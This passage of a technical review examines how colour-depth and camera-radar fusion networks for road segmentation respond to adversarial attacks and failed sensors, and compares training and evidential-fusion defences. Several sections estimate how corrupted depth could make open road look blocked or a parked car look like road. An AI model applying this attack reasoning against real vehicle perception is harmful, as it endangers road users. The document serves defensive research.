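In the KITTI experiment, attacks on depth did more damage to car detection than attacks on colour. *Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Zheng, Demetrio and colleagues, 2023) found the reverse for RCFusion, a network that identifies household objects. Like SNE-RoadSeg, RCFusion has two encoders and uses a colour image and a depth image encoded as surface normals, but it gives one label per image instead of one per pixel.

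PGD attacks on colour alone reduced accuracy to zero about as easily as PGD attacks on both inputs, while attacks on depth alone needed larger changes. When Zheng and colleagues put patches on the colour image and left depth intact, RCFusion was almost as vulnerable as a colour-only network.

They explain this by comparing the features in successive layers. These features resemble each other more in the layers that process depth than in those that process colour, which they take as a sign that the depth layers compute a simpler function that reacts less to small changes. This is a conjecture. The fusion network may instead rely less on depth, so that changing depth does little harm, and this could explain the result at least as well. On one of their two datasets, a network using only depth recognised 40% of objects, compared with 87% for one using only colour.

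In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found an even clearer asymmetry. They tested five networks that combine camera and radar data, two for object detection and three for depth estimation. They corrupted the camera images with various blurs and a lens distortion, and the radar data by adding points, removing points or changing their distances. The table compares two of the networks.

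| Corruption | CRN: loss of detection score | Cam&mmWave: increase in depth error |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical motion blur, weakest | 14% | 251% |
| Vertical motion blur, strongest | 25% | 412% |
| 70% of radar points removed | 3% | 3% |
| Radar distances wrong by 200% | 8% | 13% |

The percentages are relative to the undamaged score in each experiment, because CRN started at 47.3% in the camera tests and 57.5% in the radar tests. Zhou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the networks' heavy reliance on dense camera features. Radar points are sparse, and the networks filter them and give doubtful ones less weight.

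Despite its title, the study did not optimise any of these corruptions against a network. It also has no common scale for comparing the severity of blur with that of lost radar points. The study therefore shows that these networks can lose most of their radar data with little loss of performance, but not that they would resist an attacker who places false points where the filters will accept them.

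All three asymmetries fit the idea that attacking the input a network relies on most does the most damage. Tu and colleagues' results are an exception, because their successful attacks on camera-LiDAR detectors worked mainly through the image features, although LiDAR usually matters more for 3D detection. Liao and colleagues' zeroing tests measure reliance directly, but they do not show how much a small optimised change to an input can alter the network's output.

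### From these results to road networks

No published study appears to have attacked a trained network that segments road from colour and depth. The closest is *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which describes an attacker who knows SNE-RoadSeg completely and can change a limited number of pixels in both images. It calculates guarantees against such an attacker but does not carry out the attack.

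The general vulnerability should also apply to road segmentation. SNE-RoadSeg adds colour and surface-normal features without limiting how much either can contribute, and ordinary fusion failed under single-sensor attacks across several tasks and designs. An attacker with full knowledge of the network and direct access to its colour image could very probably ruin the road mask without altering the depth input. The two-input argument also applies, since it doesn't depend on the task.

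The finding that colour is the weaker input may not apply to road networks, which rely more on geometry than RCFusion does. In the simulated-road tests by Fan and colleagues, surface normals alone gave better masks than colour alone. Zheng and colleagues also changed the finished image of normals. An attacker on the sensor side would instead change the depth data from which the software computes the normals, and that computation magnifies small errors.

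The earlier KITTI example shows how much a small change in depth can alter the computed surface normals. Suppose software scales depths of up to 80 metres to 255 steps, as in a colour image, so that one step is about 0.31 metres. At a distance of 20 metres, that is nearly the gap between neighbouring rows of road, so changing alternate rows by about one step can turn the computed normal between them from vertical to horizontal. Making the same change directly in an image of normals, with 255 steps for the range from −1 to 1, would take about 127 steps. Estimators that use several neighbouring pixels reduce the effect, but an attacker who knows the estimator can take that into account.

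Giving an obstacle the smooth normals of a road is much harder, because the changes in depth have to build up from row to row. For the flat back of a car 1.5 metres high and 10 metres away, some depths would have to shift by almost 4 metres, or about 12 steps, even if the false road is allowed to slope by 6 degrees. An attack on depth alone should therefore make road look blocked more easily than it makes a car look like road. However, an optimised attack might fool the network without realistic normals, and it would take an experiment to find out.

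Detection results are also hard to convert into road segmentation scores. A detector can lose a car when one confidence value falls below a cut-off, while a road mask consists of hundreds of thousands of separate labels. Cheng and colleagues' road patches affected only two of six detectors, perhaps because most detectors depend mainly on the pixels of the objects they detect. In road segmentation, the road is the object, so a patch on it covers pixels that the network has to label.

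A useful experiment would run PGD against one trained SNE-RoadSeg or RoadFormer, attacking the colour image, the raw depth image, and both together. It would include colour-only and depth-only networks for comparison, and count obstacle pixels labelled as road separately from road pixels labelled as blocked. In a car that computes depth from its own camera, the attack on colour would also have to pass through the depth calculation.

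## Can training prepare a network for a lost or damaged sensor?

When CMNeXt lost its depth input, its score dropped mostly because of how it was trained, not because of the missing information. Training it differently should therefore recover at least part of the drop.

### Why training favours one input

Training adjusts all of a network's weights to reduce a single error. Suppose a network adds a colour part and a depth part to get a score, $s = w_c x_c + w_d x_d$. Both inputs contain the correct answer $y$, but the depth signal is twice as strong, so $x_c = y$ and $x_d = 2y$. Gradient descent on the squared error changes the weights at the rates

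$$\dot w_c \propto (y-s)\,x_c, \qquad \dot w_d \propto (y-s)\,x_d.$$

If both weights start at zero, the depth weight grows twice as fast as the colour weight, and each unit of it adds twice as much to the score. Depth's contribution to the score therefore grows four times as fast as colour's. Once the error $y-s$ reaches zero, both weights stop changing, with depth supplying 80% of the score and colour 20%. If the depth sensor then fails, the score drops to a fifth of its correct value, although colour alone could have supplied all of it with a larger weight.

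*The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes the same effect in another task. The input that reduces the error fastest dominates training, and the model becomes fragile when that input is noisy or missing. *Modality Competition* (2022) proves a more extreme version for a simplified network, in which units that initially respond to the winning input later ignore the other one. Which input wins depends partly on the random starting weights.

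Networks often favour the most informative input, but not always. *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation* (2023) reports that joint training on CREMA-D, a dataset of emotional speech, underused the video even though the video was more informative than the sound.

### Sensor dropout

Sensor dropout removes inputs at random during training, so the network can't always rely on the same one. Each training step works like this:

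1. Take a set of matching sensor images and choose at random which to keep.
2. Replace the others with a blank image, or skip their part of the network.
3. Predict the mask from what remains and compare it with the full true mask.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the error.

FuseAdapt, Zhang and Tan's network, first trains with every sensor present. After that, half of the examples keep all the sensors. In the other half, each sensor has a 50% chance of staying, and at least one always does. With only colour and depth, the network would receive both inputs in two thirds of these later examples and each alone in one sixth.

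The simple model above also shows why dropout can reduce accuracy on undamaged inputs. If training presents both inputs together, colour alone, and depth alone equally often, total squared error is smallest when each input supplies two thirds of the correct score. Colour alone then gives 67% of the correct score instead of 20%, but both inputs together give 133% instead of the correct 100% that the ordinary model gave.

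A network can avoid this trade-off if it adjusts to the number of inputs present. In the example, the network could learn to produce the whole answer from each input, then average the answers from whichever inputs it has. FuseAdapt averages its final features this way. Real networks are also non-linear, so they can learn to keep the total from overshooting.

Training can simulate the loss of some sensors more often than others. *Latent Space Guided Scenario Sampling for Multimodal Segmentation Under Missing Modalities* (2026) describes a method for aerial and satellite images that measures how much each missing-sensor case distorts the network's internal features, then uses these measurements to train on the more informative cases more often. It improved results more consistently than uniform dropout on three image sets.

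### The Robust Learning Method

In *Robust Semantic Segmentation in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pfeuffer and Dietmayer (2019) applied dropout to camera-depth segmentation of whole street scenes. They suggest that ordinary fusion learns an "AND" connection, which recognises an object only if it is clear in both inputs, and that a robust network needs an "OR" connection, which recognises an object if it is clear in either one.

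Their Robust Learning Method leaves about one training example in seven undamaged. In the rest, it either blanks one input completely or covers parts of it with white polygons. They tested the method with early fusion and with a design that joins feature maps near the end of the network. They call this design late fusion, but it is a form of middle fusion in the terms used earlier.

They tested fog on Foggy Cityscapes, an existing dataset that adds synthetic fog to Cityscapes images, and simulated rain on AtUlm, their own dataset with LiDAR depth. Neither disturbance appeared in training, and both affected only the camera image. The table shows mIoU.

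| Network | Cityscapes, clear | Dense fog | AtUlm, clear | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 64.7% | 31.4% | 51.7% | 16.4% |
| Depth only | 43.6% | 43.6% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Early fusion, ordinary training | 64.6% | 32.1% | 51.4% | 16.8% |
| Early fusion, robust training | 63.0% | 40.2% | 50.3% | 17.0% |
| Late fusion, ordinary training | 65.1% | 34.6% | 54.2% | 21.5% |
| Late fusion, robust training | 64.6% | 48.6% | 52.0% | 26.2% |

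With ordinary training, both fusion networks did worse in fog than the network that used only the intact depth data. With robust training, late fusion scored 5 points higher than depth alone in fog but 6 points lower in heavy rain. Early fusion gained less than late fusion in both conditions, and almost nothing in rain. Pfeuffer and Dietmayer attribute its smaller gains to mixing the two inputs early.

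The difference between fog and rain may come from the white polygons used in training. Dense fog turns distant parts of an image into pale, nearly uniform areas that resemble the polygons, while rain darkens the image and adds thin streaks. If this explanation is right, the network learned to discount damage mainly when it resembles its training examples.

Whether the loss on clear images is worth it depends on how common the damage is. On Cityscapes, late fusion loses 0.5 points in clear conditions and gains 14 in dense fog, so average mIoU improves if more than about 4% of driving takes place in such fog. On AtUlm, it loses 2.1 points in clear conditions and gains 4.8 in heavy rain, so heavy rain would have to make up more than about 31% of driving.

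This training lowers accuracy mainly for small objects. On clear AtUlm images, accuracy for traffic signs fell from 67.9% to 56.8%, while accuracy for road barely changed, from 97.6% to 97.7%. A road segmentation network might therefore lose little on its main score, but Pfeuffer and Dietmayer did not report whether accuracy also fell for small obstacles on the road.

They also treated the Cityscapes camera and its stereo depth as separate sensors, which they said is unrealistic. A car that computes depth from its own cameras would need training examples in which colour and depth are damaged together.

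### Balancing the sensors

EQUISeg, the network of Tan and colleagues, is designed to make the sensors contribute more equally without removing any of them. Each sensor has its own encoder branch, which also receives information from the others through attention. During training, the method averages each branch's features over all pixels of a class to get one summary per class, such as road or cars. At each step, it randomly splits DELIVER's four sensors into two "teachers" and two "students" and penalises differences between their summaries, so training regularly pushes a weak sensor's summaries towards a strong one's.

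In a smaller version of EQUISeg, this guidance raised the similarity between the LiDAR features and the fused features from 11% to 32%. The average score over all 15 sensor combinations rose from 41.5% to 44.8%. Depth remained dominant, with a 90% similarity to the fused features.

At full size, EQUISeg averages 48.2% over these combinations, against 45.0% for MAGIC, the next best of the five networks compared. With all sensors working, it scores 67.9%, just below StitchFusion's 68.2%. It helps much less with noisy sensors. At the lowest noise level, it scores 34.9%, about half its score with all sensors working and slightly below CMNeXt's 35.2%.

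*CHARM* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) argues against training that forces the sensors' features to match, because matching can weaken what each sensor adds. For example, a LiDAR scan can miss a building, and only the colour image contains lane markings. CHARM instead uses attention to "harmonise" the sensors, so that each one uses information from the others but keeps its own features.

CHARM trains the network along two paths at once. The first combines all the sensors, but at each location the attention receives the features of one randomly chosen sensor. The second uses a single sensor at a time and picks sensors with low reliability scores more often. The network has to predict the correct labels on both paths.

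Wen and colleagues tested these parts separately on DELIVER with a small encoder. Summing the sensors' features gave an average of 34% over all sensor combinations. Using the first path without its attention unit raised the average to 41.5%, adding single-sensor training raised it to 48.8%, and adding the attention unit raised it to 51.0%. The score for the best combination stayed between 62% and 64%. Most of the gain therefore came from training with incomplete inputs, which is close to sensor dropout, and only about 2 points came from the attention unit.

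CHARM's larger version averages 55.0% on DELIVER and EQUISeg averages 48.2%, but these scores can't be safely compared because the papers report different averages for the same model, CMNeXt. Wen and colleagues report 25.2%, while Tan and colleagues and Zhang and Tan both report 37.9%. On MUSES, which contains real driving data, all three papers report the same average for MAGIC, so their results can be compared more fairly.

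| Network | Encoder | Average over seven sensor combinations | All three sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | MiT-B0 | 33.3% | 49.0% |
| EQUISeg | MiT-B0 | 35.6% | 50.3% |
| CHARM | MiT-B0 | 42.2% | at most 52.3% |
| Entropy regularisation | MiT-B0 | 46.3% | 47.9% |
| BiXFormer | MiT-B0 | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| FuseAdapt | DINOv2-S | 61.3% | 77.3% |

*Reducing Unimodal Bias in Multi-Modal Semantic Segmentation with Multi-Scale Functional Entropy Regularization* (2025) introduces the entropy method, which adds a training term that rewards the network for using every sensor. Its average score is good, but it scores 60.3% with the camera alone, 12 points higher than with all three sensors. On DELIVER, it scores 55.5% with colour alone and 51.7% with all four sensors. Pushing a network to use weak sensors can evidently lower its score when all sensors work.

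*BiXFormer* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the colour image and the other sensors in separate branches and combines the branches' predictions instead of their features. Each branch proposes labelled regions. Training first matches every true region to the proposal that fits it best, whichever branch made it. This step alone could match most regions to one branch and leave the other undertrained, so a second step trains each branch on the regions matched to the other. This directly counters the competition between inputs, and BiXFormer has the best average in the table among the networks with the same encoder.

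### Predicting a missing sensor's features

FuseAdapt adds a second task to sensor dropout. When training hides a sensor, the network also has to predict the features the hidden sensor would have produced, using only the remaining sensors. This should teach it which information the sensors share.

The targets come from a teacher, a slowly updated copy of the network's trainable parts that always receives every sensor. If $\hat z_i$ is the predicted feature vector at position $i$ and $z_i$ is the teacher's, the extra training error is

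$$L_{\text{pred}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\hat z_i \cdot z_i}{\|\hat z_i\|\,\|z_i\|},$$

which is zero when every pair of vectors points in the same direction. After training, Zhang and Tan discard the teacher and the predictor, so the method doesn't slow the network down in use.

FuseAdapt averages 56.2% over the 15 sensor combinations on DELIVER, 8 points more than EQUISeg. Part of this lead probably comes from its encoder, DINOv2, which was pretrained on a very large image collection. Zhang and Tan froze the encoder and trained only small additions for each sensor. When they replaced DINOv2 with MiT-B0 on MUSES, the score with all three sensors fell from 77.3% to 57.5%, below BiXFormer's. They did not report the MiT-B0 version's scores with sensors missing.

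One comparison isolates the effect of the prediction task. It uses MCubeS, a dataset for recognising materials from colour, near-infrared and two kinds of polarisation images. With the same network and dropout, the average over all combinations was 43.7% without the prediction task and 52.9% with it. Training the network to copy the teacher's final labels instead gave 49.8%, so a general teacher accounts for much, but not all, of the gain.

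Training helped most when only a weak sensor was available. The score rose from 13.6% to 37.6% with only one of the polarisation images, and from 51.0% to 55.0% with colour alone. A road network with two informative inputs might see an improvement closer to the 4-point gain for colour.

### One camera missing on a racetrack

John and Chung's RoadFormer-SDA provides the closest test of such training on road segmentation. It takes images from two forward-facing colour cameras on an autonomous racing car and predicts a separate road mask for each view. It uses a DeepLabV3+ encoder and, despite its name, has little in common with RoadFormer.

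Each camera $s$ has a presence flag $m_s$, which is 1 if the camera works and 0 if it has failed. The network replaces the image $I_s$ of a failed camera with a learned image $N_s$:

$$\tilde I_s = m_s I_s + (1-m_s)N_s.$$

The learned image starts as a uniform average colour and changes during training to suit the encoder, which has never had to process an image of zeros. The same flag multiplies the output of every attention step that draws on that camera, so when the flag is 0, the absent camera contributes nothing to the other camera's features.

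Training has two stages. In the first, both cameras are always present, and the network learns how their views correspond. In the second, a third of the examples have both cameras, a third have only the left, and a third have only the right. When a camera is missing, the training error covers only the mask for the remaining view.

| Network | Both cameras | One missing: remaining view | One missing: absent view |
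|---|---|---|---|
| RoadFormer-SDA | 92.8% | 93.7% | 78.5% |
| DeepLabV3+ with zeros | 92.8% | 93.3% | 18.3% |

The table shows road IoU. John and Chung trained the simpler DeepLabV3+ network on the same mixture of complete and incomplete examples, but gave it zeros for the missing camera and added the two cameras' features together. This network also lost no accuracy in the remaining view, so ordinary sensor dropout was enough to preserve accuracy there. The learned image, flags and gated attention together added only 0.4 points in that view.

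Those additions matter for the view of the missing camera, where RoadFormer-SDA infers the road from the other camera's image. It scores 84.9% when the left camera is missing and 72.1% when the right one is. All four simpler networks scored exactly 18.3%, the score a network would get by labelling every pixel as road if road covers 18.3% of the image. A planner using an all-road mask would find no obstacles.

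The learned image accounts for a fairly small part of the gain. When John and Chung removed it, the score for the absent view fell by 5 points, compared with almost 24 when they removed the attention step that aligns the two cameras' brightness and colour.

These results all come from 606 pairs of small images, which John and Chung split at random into training and test sets. Frames recorded moments apart may therefore appear in both sets, which would inflate the scores. A colour-depth network also predicts only one mask, so it has no separate view that would be unaffected by the loss of a sensor.

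### Sensors that still deliver data

RoadFormer-SDA receives a flag that identifies the failed camera. FuseAdapt leaves missing sensors out of its calculation, so it also needs to know which ones are missing. Other methods receive a blank image, which a network can easily learn to recognise. A camera that is under attack or has a muddy lens still delivers data, as does a depth sensor whose image has frozen. Unless another system detects the fault, the flag still marks the sensor as working. John and Chung acknowledge that their flag doesn't cover a dirty lens or an image saturated by sunlight.

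Zhang and Tan's results suggest that training a network for missing sensors does little to prepare it for damaged ones. On DELIVER, FuseAdapt scores 11 points higher than Any2Seg, an earlier network, on average across the missing-sensor combinations. When all four sensors are present but affected by DELIVER's built-in weather and sensor faults, the two networks score almost the same, 67.4% and 67.2%. In under-exposed frames, FuseAdapt scores 61.4% and Any2Seg 65.7%. An almost black image provides little more information than a missing one, but FuseAdapt still gives every sensor's features equal weight in its final average, including the camera's.

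The teacher can also be wrong. In 18% of Zhang and Tan's comparisons on MCubeS, the network did no better with all sensors than with some removed. They warn that a corrupted sensor can mislead the teacher, and that a vehicle would need separate failure detection and a tested fallback.

A network can also be trained directly on damaged data. For indoor colour-depth segmentation, Jaganathan and Vela trained GeomPrompt-Recovery, a small network that corrects the depth image before it reaches an unchanged segmentation network. During training, 20% of the depth images stayed clean. The rest had one of seven faults, including noise, blur, holes, coarse rounding and a wrong scale, at varying severity.

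The average gain in mIoU was 2.5 points for noise, 2.0 for missing pixels and 1.4 for coarse rounding. The same group's related method for a completely missing depth image gained 6.1 points over a blank input on the same segmentation network. The correction can change a depth value by at most 80 of 255 steps, and the network computes it at one eighth of the image's resolution. It therefore can't fully restore a distant point that the sensor recorded as zero, or repair isolated pixels one by one. This may be why the gain for missing pixels falls to 1.5 points when the damage is severe.

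All seven faults also appeared in training, so these results don't show how the correction would handle an unfamiliar one. Adversarial training applies the same approach to attacks, but in detection experiments by Wang and colleagues, training against attacks on one sensor often made fusion networks less robust to attacks on the other. Unlike a blank image, which always looks the same, damaged and manipulated images vary too much for a training set to include every case.

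## Can a network tell which sensor to trust?

Besides training on simulated faults, designers can have a fusion network estimate how reliable each sensor is at each pixel and weight the sensors accordingly. Evidential fusion does this by running a separate network for each sensor, and each network outputs an amount of evidence for each class. USNet (Chang et al., 2022) applies this method to road segmentation.

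### How USNet measures evidence

USNet runs one small network on the colour image and another on surface normals, which it computes from depth with SNE-RoadSeg's estimator. The two networks exchange no features. For each pixel, each network outputs two numbers that can't be negative, the evidence $e_0$ for non-road and $e_1$ for road. Neither number has an upper limit. USNet converts them into a belief $b_k$ in each class, an uncertainty $u$ and a probability $p_k$:

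$$S = e_0 + e_1 + 2, \qquad b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{S}, \qquad p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{S}.$$

The two beliefs and the uncertainty add up to one. An ordinary network can output a road probability of 0.5 because it has no evidence or because it has strong but equal evidence for both classes, and these formulas separate the two cases. The probability is 0.5 in both, but the uncertainty is 1 with no evidence and only 0.02 with evidence of 50 for each class.

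The training error determines when a network should output a lot of evidence. Suppose it outputs evidence (0, 8), meaning 0 for non-road and 8 for road. If the pixel is road, the error is 0.11. If it isn't, the error is 2.83, plus a penalty for misleading evidence that reaches 1.31 late in training. Outputting no evidence gives an error of 1.00 either way. With the full penalty, evidence of 8 therefore gives a lower average error than none only if the network is right about such pixels more than 78% of the time. This calibration depends on the training images, which Chang and colleagues varied with blur, noise, flips and colour changes, but not with missing or false depth.

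USNet then merges the two networks' results with Dempster's combination rule. With $c$ for colour and $d$ for depth, the rule first measures the conflict $C$, the amount of belief that the two networks assign to opposite classes:

$$C = b_0^c\, b_1^d + b_1^c\, b_0^d.$$

It discards this conflicting part and scales up the rest:

$$b_k = \frac{b_k^c b_k^d + u^d b_k^c + u^c b_k^d}{1-C}, \qquad u = \frac{u^c u^d}{1-C}.$$

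Each network's belief counts for more when the other network is uncertain.

On KITTI Road, USNet reached a MaxF of 96.89%, slightly above SNE-RoadSeg's 96.75%. On the same computer it ran at 43.6 frames per second, against 4.5 for SNE-RoadSeg, mainly because its networks are much smaller (30.7 million parameters against 201.3 million). It missed less road but labeled slightly more non-road as road (1.94% against 1.70%).

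Little of that accuracy comes from the combination rule. On 36 KITTI images held out for validation, adding the two networks' outputs gave a MaxF of 97.01%, and using Dempster's rule instead raised it to 97.19%. Also collecting evidence at several scales raised it to 97.31%. Chang and colleagues show an overexposed street where USNet did better than three other networks, but they did not test USNet with a failed or manipulated sensor.

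### No evidence and false evidence

Two examples show how the rule would handle a faulty depth sensor. In both, the pixel is road and the colour network outputs evidence (0, 8). This gives $S = 10$, a belief in road of 0.8, an uncertainty of 0.2, and a road probability of 0.9.

In the first case, the depth network outputs no evidence, so its beliefs are zero, its uncertainty is 1, and there is no conflict. The fused belief in road is $1 \times 0.8 = 0.8$, and the fused uncertainty is $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$. The road probability stays at 0.9, as if the car had only a camera.

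In the second case, corrupted depth leads the depth network to output evidence (18, 0). Its belief in non-road is 0.9 and its uncertainty is 0.1. The conflict is $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, so the rule discards 72% of the combined belief and divides the rest by 0.28:

$$b_1 = \frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.28} = 0.29, \qquad b_0 = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.28} = 0.64, \qquad u = \frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.28} = 0.07.$$

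The road probability falls to 0.32, so USNet would label open road as blocked. The fused uncertainty is also lower than that of either network alone, even though their predictions conflict, so a planner that used high uncertainty as a warning would not be alerted.

The reason becomes clear when we convert the fused beliefs back into evidence. The factor $1-C$ cancels, leaving

$$e_k = e_k^c + e_k^d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, e_k^c\, e_k^d.$$

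Conflict therefore never reduces the fused evidence. When the two networks disagree completely, the product is zero, and the label follows whichever network outputs more evidence. Here, any depth evidence above 8 for non-road changes the label to non-road. The more dangerous error, labelling an obstacle as road, can happen in the same way. If colour correctly gives a parked car 8 for non-road and 0 for road, but corrupted depth gives it 0 and 18, the fused road probability is 0.68.

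*Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* (2022), from the line of work that USNet follows, lists as one of the rule's properties that uncertainty rises when the networks conflict. It rises only relative to what it would be if they agreed. If depth had output (0, 18) instead of (18, 0), the fused uncertainty would have been 0.02 rather than 0.07. Whether the networks agree or conflict, the fused uncertainty cannot exceed that of the more certain network.

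The product term also causes a problem when the two inputs are not independent. Suppose glare on one camera corrupts both the colour image and the stereo depth, and both networks output (18, 0) for a road pixel. The fused evidence for non-road is $18 + 18 + 162 = 198$, and the uncertainty drops to 0.01, because the rule counts one fault as two separate confirmations.

### Older criticism and a proposed repair

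The objection to discarding conflict is much older than USNet. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* works through a well-known example by Zadeh with three classes. One source gives 90% to A and 10% to C, and the other gives 90% to B and 10% to C. Dempster's rule discards 99% of the belief as conflict and concludes that C is certain, although each source gave it only 10%. A road mask has only two classes, so it can't produce this result, but whole-scene segmentation can. Engineers could check the amount of conflict before using the result, but *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that there is no theory for determining in advance when the result is trustworthy.

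Xu, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning*, object that uncertainty should rise when a conflicting or unreliable source joins. Their method for classification averages the evidence instead of adding it. In the second case this gives (9, 4), a road probability of 0.33 and an uncertainty of 0.13. The uncertainty is now higher than that of the depth network, but the label is still wrong. Nor does the higher uncertainty come from the conflict, since their formula uses only the two separate uncertainties,

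$$u = \frac{2u^c u^d}{u^c + u^d},$$

and would give 0.13 even if the networks agreed. Xu and colleagues also define a separate conflict measure, which is 0.61 here on a scale from 0 to 1. That would be a better alarm than the uncertainty, but they use it in training, to bring the networks into agreement on normal data.

### Does a dead sensor produce zero evidence?

The first case works well because the depth network outputs no evidence, but a real sensor failure may not produce that output. A network given a blank image still computes an answer, and unless it was trained on blank images, nothing ensures that the answer will be cautious.

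*A Conflict-Guided Evidential Multimodal Fusion for Semantic Segmentation* (Deregnaucourt, Laghmara and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence of this from whole-scene segmentation. Its method, ECoLaF, runs a separate network on each of DELIVER's four sensors and merges the outputs with Dempster's rule. Each network can express uncertainty by assigning part of its output to "any class". A version without ECoLaF's protective step had an mIoU of 46.4% with all sensors working. Replacing the depth image with zeros reduced this to 1.1%, although the colour, LiDAR and event-camera images were intact.

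A network that gave every pixel the same label would score 1.1% over 25 classes if that class covered 28% of the image. The depth network's output for the blank image apparently had near-total certainty, so it outweighed the other three networks' outputs under Dempster's rule. A version with a different type of network fell less, from 49.8% to 12.7%. USNet might do better because its training penalises false evidence more directly, but there appears to be no published test of this.

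### Masking depth that is known to be invalid

If software can already identify missing depth values, the network doesn't need to estimate their reliability. *Adaptive-Mask Fusion Network for Segmentation of Drivable Road and Negative Obstacle* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea in AMFNet, an RGB-depth network that segments road and "negative obstacles" such as potholes. The stereo camera records a depth of 0 wherever it can't measure, for example beyond its range.

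They first trained eight earlier fusion networks on their dataset of 8,752 real images, once with colour alone and once with colour and depth. All eight had a lower mIoU with depth added. For RoadSeg, the segmentation network in SNE-RoadSeg, mIoU fell from 67.1% to 66.3%. Most of that drop came from potholes, where IoU fell from 6.8% to 4.8%, while road IoU fell only from 96.2% to 95.9%.

AMFNet creates a mask $M$ that is 1 where depth is valid and 0 where it is missing. From the colour features $F_c$ and depth features $F_d$, it also computes a depth weight $w$ between 0 and 1. The weighted sum at each level of the encoder is

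$$F = (1 - wM)\,F_c + wM\,F_d.$$

Where depth is missing, $M$ is 0 and only the colour features remain, so AMFNet can switch depth off completely, which RoadFormer cannot do. With this design, adding depth raised mIoU from 67.5% to 68.4% and pothole IoU from 8.0% to 10.2%.

The masking may not account for the whole gain, because each fusion block also includes two attention steps and Feng and colleagues did not test the mask without them. The mask also does not remove every effect of missing depth, since features at a valid pixel depend partly on the pixels around it.

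AMFNet offers no protection in the second worked case because its mask only detects zeros, so it treats false but plausible depth as valid. Filling gaps before the depth image reaches the network, as is usual with LiDAR, would also hide the missing values unless the software kept the original mask.

### Can conflict identify the faulty sensor?

ECoLaF's protective step needs no list of invalid pixels. At each pixel it measures how far each sensor's output is from the others and averages these distances into a conflict score $K_i$ for sensor $i$. It then keeps only a share $\alpha_i$ of that sensor's beliefs,

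$$\alpha_i = \sqrt{1 - K_i^2},$$

and moves the rest to "any class" before applying Dempster's rule. A sensor that disagrees with all the others loses the most influence. The step has no weights to train.

On DELIVER, ECoLaF raised the score with depth blanked from 1.1% to 22.8% and barely changed the score with all sensors working. Averaged over all 15 sensor combinations, the better version of ECoLaF scored 32.4%, and CMNeXt scored 30.9% in the same tests. With every sensor working, CMNeXt scored 53.0% and ECoLaF scored 49.3%.

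In the second worked case, ECoLaF makes the result less certain but does not correct the label. With only two sensors, the distance from colour to depth is the same as from depth to colour, so both get the same discount. The discount leaves 93% of each sensor's beliefs, and the fused result is 0.56 for non-road, 0.32 for road and 0.11 for "any class".

*Fusion of Semantic Segmentation Models for Vehicle Perception Tasks* (Giurgi, Dezert and colleagues, 2024) combines the outputs of separate networks for camera images and LiDAR depth images. It describes Dempster's rule as sometimes "dictatorial" and tests two alternatives on KITTI scenes labelled as road, vehicle or background. One returns the conflicting belief to the classes that caused it. The other counts each network's most likely class as a vote and gives more weight to the network whose probabilities are less spread out (lower entropy).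 Voting did better on road, with an IoU of 80.6% against 77.5%, but the validation set had only 13 images and no deliberate faults.

Applied to the second worked case, all of these rules label the road pixel as non-road:

| Rule | Road probability | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule (USNet) | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Averaged evidence | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Conflict discount (ECoLaF) | 0.36 | 0.11 |
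| Entropy-weighted vote | 0.43 | not defined |

Each rule treats the two sensors alike, so in a straight disagreement it favours the more confident one.

A third sensor changes the result. Suppose colour and a third independent sensor both give (0, 8), while corrupted depth gives (98, 0). Under plain Dempster's rule, the fused belief in road is 0.32, so one very confident sensor outweighs two correct ones. ECoLaF discounts depth more than the others, which raises the belief in road to 0.67. It discounts sensors less in road segmentation than in whole-scene segmentation because its conflict formula depends on the number of classes. ECoLaF can discount a sensor's beliefs by up to 62% with 25 classes, but by at most 10% with two.

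### Learning from labelled faults

When two sensors disagree, a system needs other information to tell which one to trust. Wang and Qin's *ReSUL* (2026) reports that ReCoLaF, the 2026 successor to ECoLaF, adds an estimate of how reliable each sensor is for each class. Wang and Qin's own method, for colour-thermal segmentation, learns from images with simulated faults. It compares the predictions a network makes with both sensors, without one of them, and with a realigned thermal image. A small router network then learns to predict which option gives the lowest error in each region.

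When the thermal image was badly displaced, the router raised mIoU from the reference network's 37.8% to 54.6%, and it left accuracy on clean images practically unchanged. Most of that gain came from realigning the thermal image, since using the realigned image everywhere worked almost as well.

Picking out the faulty sensor was much harder. The router detected only 30% of the regions where dropping the colour image would have reduced the error, and 53% of those where dropping the thermal image would have. The test conditions included the kinds of fault used to train the router, so the faulty sensor would probably be even harder to identify under an unfamiliar fault or an attack.

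Most fusion papers report only the final accuracy, which can hide this weakness. *Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) proposes a direct score, which is 0 if a model gives the corrupted input more credibility than the clean one and 1 otherwise. USNet would score 0 in the second worked case.

### Rejected depth is not free space

When a system can't tell which measurement is right, it can leave out the doubtful one. *Reliability-Guided RGB-D Sensor Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (Tsai, 2026) applies this to an indoor robot that maps free and occupied cells with a depth camera. Glare from polished floors and glass makes the camera report obstacles that don't exist or distances that are far too long. In such maps, a depth measurement normally marks the cell at the measured distance as occupied and clears the cells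 in front of it, so a distance that is too long can erase a real obstacle.

A small network predicts the reliability $R$ of each depth pixel from the colour image, the depth image and the change in depth since the previous frame. Tsai trained it on reference depth $D^*$, built from five frames that a separate LiDAR helped to align. The target for a measured depth $D$ is

$$R^* = \exp\left(-\frac{|D - D^*|}{\sigma(D^*)}\right),$$

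where $\sigma$ is the camera's normal error at that distance. An error of 10 centimetres gives a reliability of about 0.38 at 5 metres but less than 0.01 at 2 metres, where the camera should be much more precise.

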